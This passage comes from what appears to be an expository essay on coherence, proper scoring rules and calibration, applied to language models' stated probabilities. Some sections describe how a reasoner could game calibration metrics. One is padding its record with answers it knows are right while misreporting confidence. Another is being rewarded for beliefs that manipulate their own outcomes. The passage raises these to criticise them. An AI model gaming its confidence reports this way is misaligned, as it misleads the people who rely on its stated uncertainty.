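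Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the theorem to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if every coherent credence expects to do best by reporting itself, and continuous if the score never jumps as a credence changes. For any such rule:

- Every incoherent belief state is dominated by some coherent one.
- No coherent belief state is dominated, and no other state even matches its score or betters it in every case.

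The proof is easiest to see on a square, with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The corner (1, 0) represents rain, and (0, 1) represents no rain. The coherent states form the line between those corners. The program's state, (0.6, 0.6), lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The shortest path between these two points meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either corner is therefore 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52, where 0.02 is the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5) and 0.50 is the squared distance from there to the corner. The Brier score is half the squared distance to the corner for the actual outcome, so it is 0.26 for (0.6, 0.6) and 0.25 for (0.5, 0.5), whether or not it rains.

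With n statements, the square becomes an n-dimensional cube. The coherent states are all the weighted averages of the corners that represent possible outcomes, where the weights are the probabilities of those outcomes. Each proper scoring rule has its own measure of separation, d(y, x), which takes the place of squared distance. If x is an incoherent state and g is the coherent state nearest to it, then for every possible outcome y,

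d(y, g) ≤ d(y, x) − d(g, x).

Since d(g, x) is greater than 0, g is closer than x to every outcome, which proves the first claim.

For the second claim, suppose that some state g scores at least as well as a coherent state f in every case. The difference d(y, g) − d(y, f) is a linear function of y, so if g is at least as close as f to every possible corner, it is at least as close to every weighted average of those corners. Since f is such an average, g is at least as close to f as f is to itself. The separation of f from itself is 0, so the separation between f and g is also 0, and g equals f.

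Predd and colleagues assumed that the total score is the sum of the scores of individual credences. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), later proofs dropped this assumption but still assumed continuity. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) extends the approach to reasoners with opinions on infinitely many statements.

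### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that at least one coherent state is certain to score better than a given incoherent one. Credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain are coherent, but if it stays dry they score 0.81, about three times as bad as the program's original credences of 0.6 and 0.6. The only coherent states certain to beat the original are those that give rain a credence between about 0.49 and 0.51. Even the obvious repair, which keeps 0.6 for rain and lowers the credence in no rain to 0.4, makes the score worse if it stays dry.

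The weather program can calculate a repair that is certain to bring it closer to the truth, although here the gain is only 0.01. The robot with the dark lamp had no such guarantee, because it might have discarded a true belief when it restored consistency.

The guarantee also depends on the scoring rule. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, describes drawing one ball at random from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Suppose the score is the sum of the gaps between each credence and the truth (1 or 0), without squaring, so that lower is better. Whichever ball is drawn, coherent credences of 1/3 in each colour score 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while incoherent credences of 0 in each score 1, which is better. Defenders of the accuracy argument exclude this rule because it is not proper, so their argument depends on the case for requiring proper rules.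 Levinstein finds it hard to justify that requirement by reflecting on accuracy alone.

Both states must also contain credences in the same statements. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a reasoner whose only opinion is a credence of 1 in a tautology has a perfect average Brier score. This single credence therefore dominates the credences of 0.5 and 0.5, even though they are coherent. Jennifer Carr began the study of such comparisons in 2015, and Richard Pettigrew later proved that no way of making them satisfies every condition that seems desirable. Scoring a reasoner on the same statements before and after a revision prevents it from improving its score by dropping difficult questions.

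### Different rules, different repairs

Whether a repair to incoherent credences is certain to improve them can depend on the choice of proper scoring rule. Suppose a program has a credence of 0.99 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. Under the Brier score, a coherent replacement is certain to be better if its credence in rain is between about 0.65 and 0.78. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the range is about 0.70 to 0.93. Moving to 0.85 is therefore certain to improve the logarithmic score, but it would worsen the Brier score if it didn't rain.

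In this example, a credence of 0.75 would be safe on both rules. Aaron Bronfman pointed out that if many rules count as legitimate, there may be no credence that is safe on all of them. A reasoner that has not settled on a rule might then find that every coherent alternative does worse than its current credences in some case, by some legitimate rule, and could argue that it has no reason to change them.

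One reply to Bronfman's objection is that only one scoring rule is correct, usually the Brier score. Another is that the choice of rule reflects what each reasoner values. Levinstein ties the rule to the decisions that a reasoner expects to face, and also doubts that the objection succeeds. The objection is weaker against a reasoner that has already adopted a rule, because some alternative is certain to score better by that rule than the reasoner's incoherent beliefs. Anyone who claims that a repair improved a belief state should name the rule used to judge it.

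### When the evidence points elsewhere

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different problem in 2012. A reasoner knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Its credence in heads is 0.7, which matches the evidence, but its credence in tails is 0.6. Under the Brier score, every state that dominates this one, meaning that it is more accurate however the coin lands, has a credence in heads other than 0.7. In the coherent states that dominate it, the credence in heads is between about 0.53 and 0.57. The reasoner can therefore guarantee a gain in accuracy only by abandoning the one credence that its evidence supports.

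Joyce and Pettigrew have both defended the accuracy argument against this objection. The case looks less troubling because a known chance of 0.7 for heads implies a known chance of 0.3 for tails, so the evidence shows which credence is wrong. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are not certain to beat the original ones, since they score 0.49 if the coin lands tails, which is worse than the original 0.325. But when each outcome is weighted by its known chance, their expected score is 0.21, compared with 0.255 for the original credences and 0.2325 for the nearest coherent ones, 0.55 and 0.45.

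A second theorem generalises this calculation. If a reasoner's credences are neither a possible chance function given its evidence nor a mixture of such functions, then under a continuous proper scoring rule, some alternative has a better expected score according to every possible chance function. For the coin, this rules out every pair of credences except 0.7 and 0.3. The theorem needs the extra premise that a reasoner should defer to known chances, which is plausible but requires its own defence. Easwaran and Fitelson's case therefore doesn't justify incoherent credences, but it does show that a repair guaranteed to improve the score need not be the best one. Dominance shows that a belief state is flawed, but the evidence has to determine which beliefs should replace it.

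### Beliefs that change what they are about

The dominance argument compares the scores of two belief states in the same possible world. That comparison can mislead if adopting a belief changes which world is actual. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mind-reader controls whether X is true. If someone has a credence of 0.8 in X and 0.1 in its denial, the mind-reader makes X true, and these incoherent credences score 0.025, where lower is better. For any other credences, the mind-reader makes X false if the credence in X is above 0.5 and true otherwise. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 dominate the original ones because they score 0.0225 rather than 0.025 if X is true, and 0.7225 rather than 0.725 if X is false. But anyone who switches to them makes X false and scores 0.7225. No coherent credences can score better than 0.25 in this example.

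*The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) discusses at length a related case that Hilary Greaves published in 2013. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, while ten more children wait in a summerhouse. The children can read her mind, and each has a 1 − 0.5x chance of coming out, where x is her credence that there is a child in front of her. If she believes her eyes, each child has a 0.5 chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, and her Brier score (lower is more accurate) across the eleven statements is 2.5/11, or about 0.23. If she persuades herself that nobody is there, all ten children will come out and she can be certain of it. Her score is then 1/11, or about 0.09, so maximising accuracy seems to require her to deny what she sees.

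Joyce and Pettigrew accept that dominance reasoning fails when beliefs influence what they are about, and restrict the argument for coherence accordingly. Konek and Levinstein instead distinguish the act of adopting a belief from the state of holding it. On their view, an act is good if it brings about what the person wants, so if Emily wants only accuracy, her best act is to deny that the child is there. A belief state is good if it fits the world as it is. Once all the children are outside, Emily's state is irrational because a credence of 1 in all eleven statements would fit the world better, even though adopting it would probably send some of the children back in. Michael Caie and Selim Berker conclude instead that the accuracy argument for coherence should be abandoned.

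Konek and Levinstein's distinction seems right for judging a belief state, but a practical danger remains. A developer who selects among systems by accuracy scores alone is choosing between acts, and would reward a system for taking Emily's bribe if its beliefs could influence the answers. The original argument still holds for questions whose answers the reasoner's beliefs do not affect, which include most factual questions.

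### Reasoners that cannot be fully coherent

Coherence requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however long and complicated. Suppose that a program knows a long formula is either a tautology or a contradiction, but has no time to find out which. If the formula is a tautology, a credence of 1 scores 0 in every possible case, which is better than the 0.25 scored by a credence of 0.5. But the program cannot identify the better credence without doing the calculation it has no time for. Guessing would not help, because a credence of 1 in a contradiction scores 1. An intermediate credence is more reasonable here, even though it is incoherent. Pettigrew, following a suggestion by Ian Hacking, has explored how the accuracy argument might work for reasoners who do not know all the logical facts.

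Even checking whether a set of bets is a Dutch book can be hard. A comment on the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* gives a short proof. Take n statements of the form "p and not q and r", and offer a bet on each that costs 1 and pays n + 1. Someone who buys all the bets spends n, and makes a profit if at least one statement is true. The profit is certain only if, in every possible case, at least one statement is true. Computer scientists know of no efficient general method for checking this when the list of statements is long.

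If full coherence is out of reach, it matters whether less incoherence is better than more, and answering that requires a way to measure incoherence. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compares measures based on the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book, adjusted for the size of the bets, with measures based on the distance to the nearest coherent credences. She favours one Dutch book measure and the corresponding distance measure. On a simple version of the betting approach, the weather program loses 20 cents on bets with total stakes of 2 dollars, so its incoherence is 0.1. Credences of 0.9 and 0.9 would lose 80 cents on the same bets, for an incoherence of 0.4. Neither calculation requires knowing tomorrow's weather, so an experimenter can measure the incoherence of a language model's stated probabilities without having the right answers.

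Partial repair helps if it goes in the right direction. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) showed that, for suitable scoring rules, moving partway towards the nearest coherent state always improves accuracy and reduces incoherence. If the weather program moves halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, its score is certain to fall from 0.26 to 0.2525, which is three quarters of the gain from a full repair. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek reports Staffel's further result that some move of this kind also reduces a reasoner's exposure to Dutch books, though he argues that her explanation of why less incoherence is better needs a small adjustment.

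Other ways of reducing incoherence carry no such guarantee. If the program keeps its credence in rain at 0.6 and lowers its credence in no rain from 0.6 to 0.45, the two add up to 1.05 instead of 1.20. But if no rain falls, the program's score worsens from 0.26 to 0.33.

A reasoner with limited computation can also work on a few statements at a time. When the total score is the sum of the scores for individual credences, the dominance theorem applies to any part of a belief state. Even if the program has a million other credences, moving its two rain credences to 0.5 each lowers the total in every possible case, because the other scores do not change. Making one group of credences coherent may make an overlapping group incoherent, but each such repair is still certain to improve the total. So a reasoner can benefit from local checks without becoming coherent overall.

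It is less clear whether those checks are the best use of the program's time. Suppose it can either repair its rain credences or consult a forecaster whose confident predictions, of rain or of dry weather, are right nine times in ten. The repair improves its score from 0.26 to 0.25. Suppose instead that the forecaster predicts rain and the program adopts credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. It is still incoherent, but its expected score is 0.095. Correcting 0.2 to 0.1 would lower the expected score only slightly, to 0.09. Most of the gain comes from the forecaster being right as often as its confidence implies, which coherence does not require.

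## Is a well-calibrated reasoner a better one?

A reasoner is calibrated if, for every credence x, a share x of the statements it gives that credence are true. A calibrated forecaster who gives rain a credence of 0.9 on a hundred days sees rain on about ninety of them. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes calibration as the de facto standard for judging the confidence of language models. Calibration is useful because anyone who relies on a calibrated model knows how often to expect a mistake. But a revision can improve calibration while moving beliefs further from the truth.

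### Measuring calibration

An experimenter needs many statements with known truth values. Since a model can state almost any number, most experimenters sort its credences into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. For each bin they compare the mean credence, m, with the share of statements that are true, a. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of statements in each bin, n, out of a total of N:

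ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − m|

A perfectly calibrated reasoner has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 in a large enough test. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between the reasoner's mean credence and the share of all the tested claims that are true. Some studies square the gap for each group of claims with similar credences, average the squares and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight.

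The choice of bins can greatly change the ECE. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a credence of 0.6, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with a credence of 0.9, of which 70 are right. With a separate bin for each credence, the gap between credence and the share of right answers is 0.2 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.2. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the mean credence and the share of right answers are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0 because the underconfidence and overconfidence cancel out.

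Narrow bins cause the opposite problem: a small test split into many bins makes a reasoner look worse calibrated than it is. If a perfectly calibrated reasoner gives ten independent statements a credence of 0.5, the share that are true will differ from 0.5 by about 0.12 on average, just by chance. With only one such statement, the difference is always 0.5. Matta and colleagues use 20 bins and other recent studies use 10 or 15, so their figures are not strictly comparable.

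### Why a miscalibrated forecaster can be more accurate

In a constructed example, three forecasters estimate the chance of rain on each of the same ten days, five of which turn out wet. Ann gives rain a credence of 0.5 every day. Ben gives it 0.8 on five days, four of them wet, and 0.2 on the other five, one of them wet. Cara gives 0.9 where Ben gives 0.8, and 0.1 where he gives 0.2. Ann and Ben are perfectly calibrated, while Cara is overconfident. Yet Cara's Brier score is 0.17, much better than Ann's 0.25 and only slightly worse than Ben's 0.16.

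The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that explain such cases. Take all the days on which a forecaster gave rain the same credence p, and let o be the share of those days that were wet. Each wet day adds (1 − p)² to the total and each dry day adds p², so the average for the group is

o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's miscalibration. The second remains even if the credence matches the share exactly, and it is largest when the group is an even mixture of wet and dry days. Now average over all the groups, and let r be the share of wet days overall. The average of o(1 − o) equals r(1 − r) minus the average of (o − r)², which gives

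Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average of (p − o)², so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average of (o − r)² and measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), which depends only on the weather.

| Forecaster | Credences | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
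| Ann | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cara | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Cara loses 0.01 by exaggerating, but gains 0.09 over Ann by knowing which days are likely to be wet. The split is exact only if every case in a group has the same credence. If the groups are bins, differences in credence within each bin leave a small remainder.

### What recalibration can and cannot add

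Using only her own track record, Cara could improve her score from 0.17 to 0.16 by saying 0.8 whenever she would have said 0.9, and 0.2 whenever she would have said 0.1. She would know no more about the weather on any particular day, and her resolution would stay at 0.09.

Developers often correct language models in a similar way, using temperature scaling. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes how they use questions with known answers to fit a single number, T, which rescales the raw scores behind the model's probabilities. With two possible answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. If T is about 1.58, Cara's odds of 9 to 1 become 4 to 1, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.1 becomes 0.2.

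Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence with a single number, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), it cut one model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.218 to 0.025 on one task, but only from 0.275 to 0.223 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For a version of the model trained differently, it nearly doubled the ECE on TruthfulQA, from 0.105 to 0.206. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) reports that temperature scaling brought only marginal gains and severely worsened calibration in some settings.

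A reasoner can also be well calibrated by being vague. If Ben started saying 0.5 every day, he would remain perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.25. Matta and colleagues make the same point about a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

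A reasoner can also improve its calibration by misreporting its confidence. Suppose it has given ten statements a credence of 0.8, and only seven are true. If it then gives a credence of 0.8 to five simple sums that it knows to be right, 12 of its 15 statements are true and it is perfectly calibrated. Rewarding calibration alone would not discourage this. Under the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, a reasoner expects a worse score if it understates its confidence in the sums.

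### Which cases belong together?

Calibration depends on how an evaluator groups the cases. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to 100 statements about chemistry, of which 90 are true, and to 100 about history, of which 50 are true. It is perfectly calibrated over all 200, underconfident about chemistry and overconfident about history. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which developers had calibrated a version of the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. It was well calibrated on a different mathematics test but still poorly calibrated on factual questions.

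Matta and colleagues add that even a calibrated model is miscalibrated on the questions it answers wrongly, since none of those answers is right. This is less worrying than miscalibration on a particular subject, because a user can tell chemistry from history before asking, but nobody can pick out in advance the questions the model will get wrong.

Because calibration is measured over groups of statements, it also cannot be used to grade a single revision. For one statement, the share of truths is either 0 or 1, so only complete certainty could match it. In the earlier medical example, we cannot use calibration to judge whether the system was right to raise its credence in an infection from 0.5 to 0.9. We can only use it to assess the policy of answering 0.9 after such a test result, by checking whether about 90% of many patients with that result had the infection.

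Comparing a model's calibration before and after it reasons is even harder, because the two confidence estimates may be about different things. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model's confidence before reasoning is an estimate of how likely it is to solve the problem, while its confidence afterwards is an estimate of whether the answer it reached is correct. To judge a revision, an experimenter has to ask the model about the same statement both times.

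### Why coherent reasoners expect to be calibrated

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) cites a 1982 theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. The forecaster in the theorem gives a credence in rain each day, learns whether it rained, and conditionalizes on what happened before making the next forecast.

A forecaster's error on a given day is the truth value (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus its credence in rain. If its credence is 0.8, it expects an error of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0. The expected error is zero every day, whatever the weather has been so far. The forecaster therefore expects its errors to tend to cancel out, like winnings from a series of fair bets. According to its credences, the expected square of the average error over n days is at most 1/(4n), so the average over 2,500 days is typically within about 0.01 of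 zero. The same reasoning applies to any set of days the forecaster selects before seeing their weather, such as those on which its credence is 0.8. The forecaster is certain that the average error will shrink to zero as the number of days grows.

The theorem is about what the forecaster expects, which can be quite wrong. Someone who is certain that a fair coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads on each toss can be coherent. They expect 90% of the tosses to land heads, but only about 50% will. The theorem also implies that a coherent forecaster gives zero credence to being miscalibrated forever, which looks more like overconfidence than a virtue.

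The theorem also assumes that the reasoner gets feedback. Suppose a reasoner knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks these equally likely. If it never sees the results, its credence in heads is 0.5 on every toss. These credences are coherent, but the reasoner knows that either all the tosses or none of them will land heads, so it knows it will be miscalibrated. Language models usually answer test questions without learning whether their earlier answers were right, so the theorem would not apply even to a perfectly coherent model.

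### Calibration as the aim of belief

Some philosophers have argued in the opposite direction, from calibration to coherence. Bas van Fraassen did so in 1983, and Abner Shimony and Marc Lange later developed their own versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* sets out two premises. The first is that a credence should match the frequency of truths among relevantly similar statements, and the second is that a reasoner should not adopt credences that could not possibly do so. The weather program with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain violates the second, because no series of days is 60% wet and 60% dry.

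Under suitable assumptions about which statements are similar, credences can match the frequencies in some possible world if and only if they are coherent and each is a ratio of whole numbers. To allow other credences, such as 1/√2, defenders of the argument can require only that a match be possible as closely as desired, or they can appeal to the frequency that would emerge if similar cases continued without end.

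James Joyce and Teddy Seidenfeld objected that calibration is the wrong aim. Suppose the first of 1,000 coin tosses lands heads and all the others land tails. A credence of 0.001 that the first toss landed heads is perfectly calibrated, since one in a thousand similar statements is true. A credence of 0.993 is miscalibrated, although it is much closer to the truth. Defenders of calibration reply that this begs the question, because they think credences should match frequencies rather than the truth. But if a witness saw the first toss land heads, it would be strange to deny that raising her credence from 0.001 to 0.993 was an improvement.

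A defender could say that a toss with a witness is no longer similar to the others. The argument then depends heavily on which cases count as similar, and its supporters treat that choice as part of the reasoner's state of mind. But an evaluator can hardly let a reasoner choose the groups used to measure its calibration.

Alan Hájek's criticisms of theories that define chance by hypothetical frequencies also apply here. There may be no fact about how often a coin would land heads if people tossed it forever. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson questioned the second premise, which requires a reasoner to keep the best possible outcome open whatever the risk. By the same logic, someone would have to turn down a sure £99 for a gamble that pays £100 or nothing. Joyce's own argument for coherence avoids all these problems, because it is based on closeness to the truth and doesn't need similar cases.

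### How well calibrated are current language models?

Recent models are often overconfident, but by very different amounts. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated almost all its answers 90 or higher. On the standard version of the questions, the 123 answers it rated this highly had a mean confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

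The most extreme recent result comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its mean stated probability of success was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. The ECE of 0.513 almost exactly equals the gap between those two figures, so the model was overconfident across the range of probabilities it stated. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a constant credence of 0.103 would have scored about 0.09, though nobody knew that rate beforehand. The study does not show how the model would have judged the conjectures it did not choose, and results on unsolved problems are a poor guide to its calibration on ordinary questions.

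*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But it ranks calibration by Brier score, which also improves with resolution. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.103, even though it was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Two models scored better than the human tester.

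### The effect of training after pretraining

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. According to the theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), if a model can tell from a question alone how likely it is to give each answer, ordinary pretraining should leave it calibrated on questions like those in its training data. The theory gives no reason to expect this calibration to survive reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule that out.

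The evidence on whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) harms calibration is mixed. OpenAI reported that it worsened the calibration of GPT-4. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with an RLHF-trained version, using 200 questions per task. They measured a model's confidence as the share of 16 sampled answers that agreed. The RLHF version had a slightly lower calibration error, 0.325 instead of 0.365. But the chance that a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than guessing. Judged by calibration alone, the training helped, even though the model's confidence no longer separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

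Even a calibrated model can mislead its users. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is internally 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer without qualification. A reader who fully believes every answer gets a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.21 for the model's own credences.

### The effect of longer reasoning

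Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary versions of the same underlying models, on six sets of 1,000 questions. The reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its ordinary counterpart, although their accuracy was about the same. Calibration worsened when the experimenters removed the steps in which a model explored alternatives or backtracked. The count of 33 may be too high, because two of the six models have identical figures throughout the main results, which looks like a copying error.

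The same experiments show that a better-calibrated model can give less accurate answers. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time and its non-reasoning counterpart 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the better Brier score (0.251 against 0.269). Both measures compare a model's confidence in its own answers with whether those answers are correct, so a model that is often wrong can still score well by giving its wrong answers low confidence.

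Other studies found that reasoning made calibration worse, but much of the disagreement depends on how the studies measured confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that work with both images and text. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of their token probabilities, in one case raising the ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. But when confidence was measured by how often repeated answers agreed, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. A likely explanation is that once a model has written an argument for an answer, it gives that answer a high probability whether or not the argument is sound.

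In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models statements from climate reports and asked how confident experts were in each one. Longer reasoning made the models' ratings increasingly overconfident. The study compared those ratings with the experts' labels, not with whether the statements were true, so it measured agreement with experts rather than calibration in the usual sense. Models that could search the web matched the labels up to 89.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best model without search, but some of them may have found the labelled reports.

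Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, also warn of growing overconfidence, but their evidence is weak. They used only 47 trick questions, and for Llama 3.1 8B the reported ECE falls from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that the model's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 throughout. ECE cannot be smaller than this gap, so the two figures cannot describe the same answers.

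### Do calibrated models obey the laws of probability?

A reasoner can be perfectly calibrated and still have incoherent credences every day. Suppose it rains on 70% of odd days and 70% of even days. On odd days a program assigns a credence of 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, and on even days it assigns 0.5 to rain and 0.3 to no rain. The statements with a credence of 0.7 are then true 70% of the time, and those with 0.3 are true 30% of the time. Those with 0.5 are true 30% of the time on odd days and 70% on even days, which averages to 50%. The program is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though its credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.2 on odd days and 0.8 on even days instead of 1.

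Matta and colleagues looked for incoherence of this kind in a Qwen reasoning model, using two-step questions. A model should never be more confident of answering the whole question than of answering the second step when given the answer to the first. With confidence measured by agreement among 16 sampled answers, the model broke this rule on 31% of questions. Chance accounts for some of these cases, since a share based on 16 samples can easily be off by 0.1. The model's stated confidence broke the rule only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because it was close to 100% for almost everything. Neither measure was well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.251 for agreement and 0.778 for stated confidence, so these results do not show how a calibrated model would behave.

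Li and colleagues come closer to testing a well-calibrated reasoner. They studied Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its developer says it trained Jev to make calibrated decisions. For each of 160 passages, exactly one of three labels was correct, and the experimenters asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. The language model Qwen3.8-27B was off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the experimenters read them from its first token. In the first-token test, it rejected both a statement and its denial in 196 of 480 pairs.

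Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. They were miscalibrated as well as incoherent, because they averaged 0.380 when exactly one in three labels was right. The experimenters could detect the error without knowing which label was right for any passage.

Coherence and calibration together are still not enough to make a good reasoner. As Li and colleagues point out, a system that gives every label a probability of 1/3, and every denial 2/3, satisfies all of their coherence checks. It is also perfectly calibrated, because exactly a third of the labels and two thirds of the denials are correct. But it gives the same answers whatever the passage says.

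## How is closeness to the truth scored, and do the scores agree?

Accuracy is closeness to the truth, and there is more than one way to measure it. The system that gives every label a probability of 1/3 is coherent and calibrated but not very accurate. Its average squared gap from the truth is 0.22, compared with 0.02 for a system that gives the right label 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each.

### Is accuracy all that matters?

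Veritism is the view that accuracy is the only basic epistemic good, so anything else that makes a belief state good does so by serving accuracy. For veritists, the ideal state gives credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, and other states are better the closer they are to it.

One rival view is that a belief is good if the evidence supports it, even if the belief is false. The system that guessed a patient's infection from the bed number came closest to the truth, but few people would call its new belief good. A veritist can reply that following the evidence is the best available way to be accurate, so guessing from bed numbers is a bad policy.

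Another view judges beliefs mainly by whether they amount to knowledge. A traveller who guesses the right road has as accurate a belief as one who knows the way, yet knowing seems better. Veritists, who hold that only truth counts, have difficulty explaining why, because on their view a reliable process adds nothing to a belief that is already true. Linda Zagzebski compared such a belief to a cup of coffee, which tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine.

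On a third view, beliefs are better when they give more understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, which is false, but it helps a student see why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. True beliefs do not always provide understanding, since a list of correct dates may explain nothing.

These objections cast doubt on the claim that accuracy is the only epistemic good, but they give no reason to ignore it. Levinstein defends its importance without relying on veritism. He assumes that all value is ultimately practical and that accurate credences are valuable because they lead to better decisions.

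### Two proper scores

The Brier score for a credence x in a statement is (1 − x)² if the statement is true and x² if it is false. The logarithmic score is −ln x if the statement is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Both are proper, meaning that a reasoner expects to do best by reporting its real credence. Suppose that its credence is p and it considers reporting x. By the same algebra as in Murphy's split, its expected Brier score is

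p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the term (x − p)² depends on the report x, and it is smallest when x = p. The expected logarithmic score is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x). Its slope is (x − p)/(x(1 − x)), which is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above it, so this score is also lowest at x = p.

The absolute difference between credence and truth value is not a proper score. For a credence of 0.7, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected difference of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but reporting 1 gives only 0.3. Training a system on this score would therefore teach it to exaggerate.

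Even the square root of the total Brier score is improper. In Levinstein's example, a reasoner has a credence of 0.9 in a statement and 0.1 in its denial. By this measure, it expects an error of 0.25 from its own credences but only 0.14 from credences of 1 and 0. Taking the square root preserves which of two belief states is closer to the truth in a given case, but it changes how much closer, and expected scores depend on that.

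Ordinary distance in space is also the square root of a sum of squares, which strengthens Levinstein's doubt that caring about accuracy alone can justify requiring proper scores. In *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue that veritism is in tension with the claim that only strictly proper scores are legitimate. Wanting honest reports gives evaluators a simpler reason to insist on proper scores.

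### When proper scores disagree

Suppose the first of three options is true and the other two are false. The logarithmic score here is −ln of the credence in the first option, and the Brier score is the sum over all three options of the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false).

| Credences | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
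| 0.48, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

The top row does better on the logarithmic score because it gives slightly more credence to the truth. It does worse on the Brier score, which also penalizes putting so much credence in a single false option.

The ranking also depends on which version of the logarithmic score is used. Levinstein's version also penalizes credence in each false option, which gives totals of 1.39 for the top row and 1.34 for the bottom row. This reverses the ranking, so it agrees with the Brier score.

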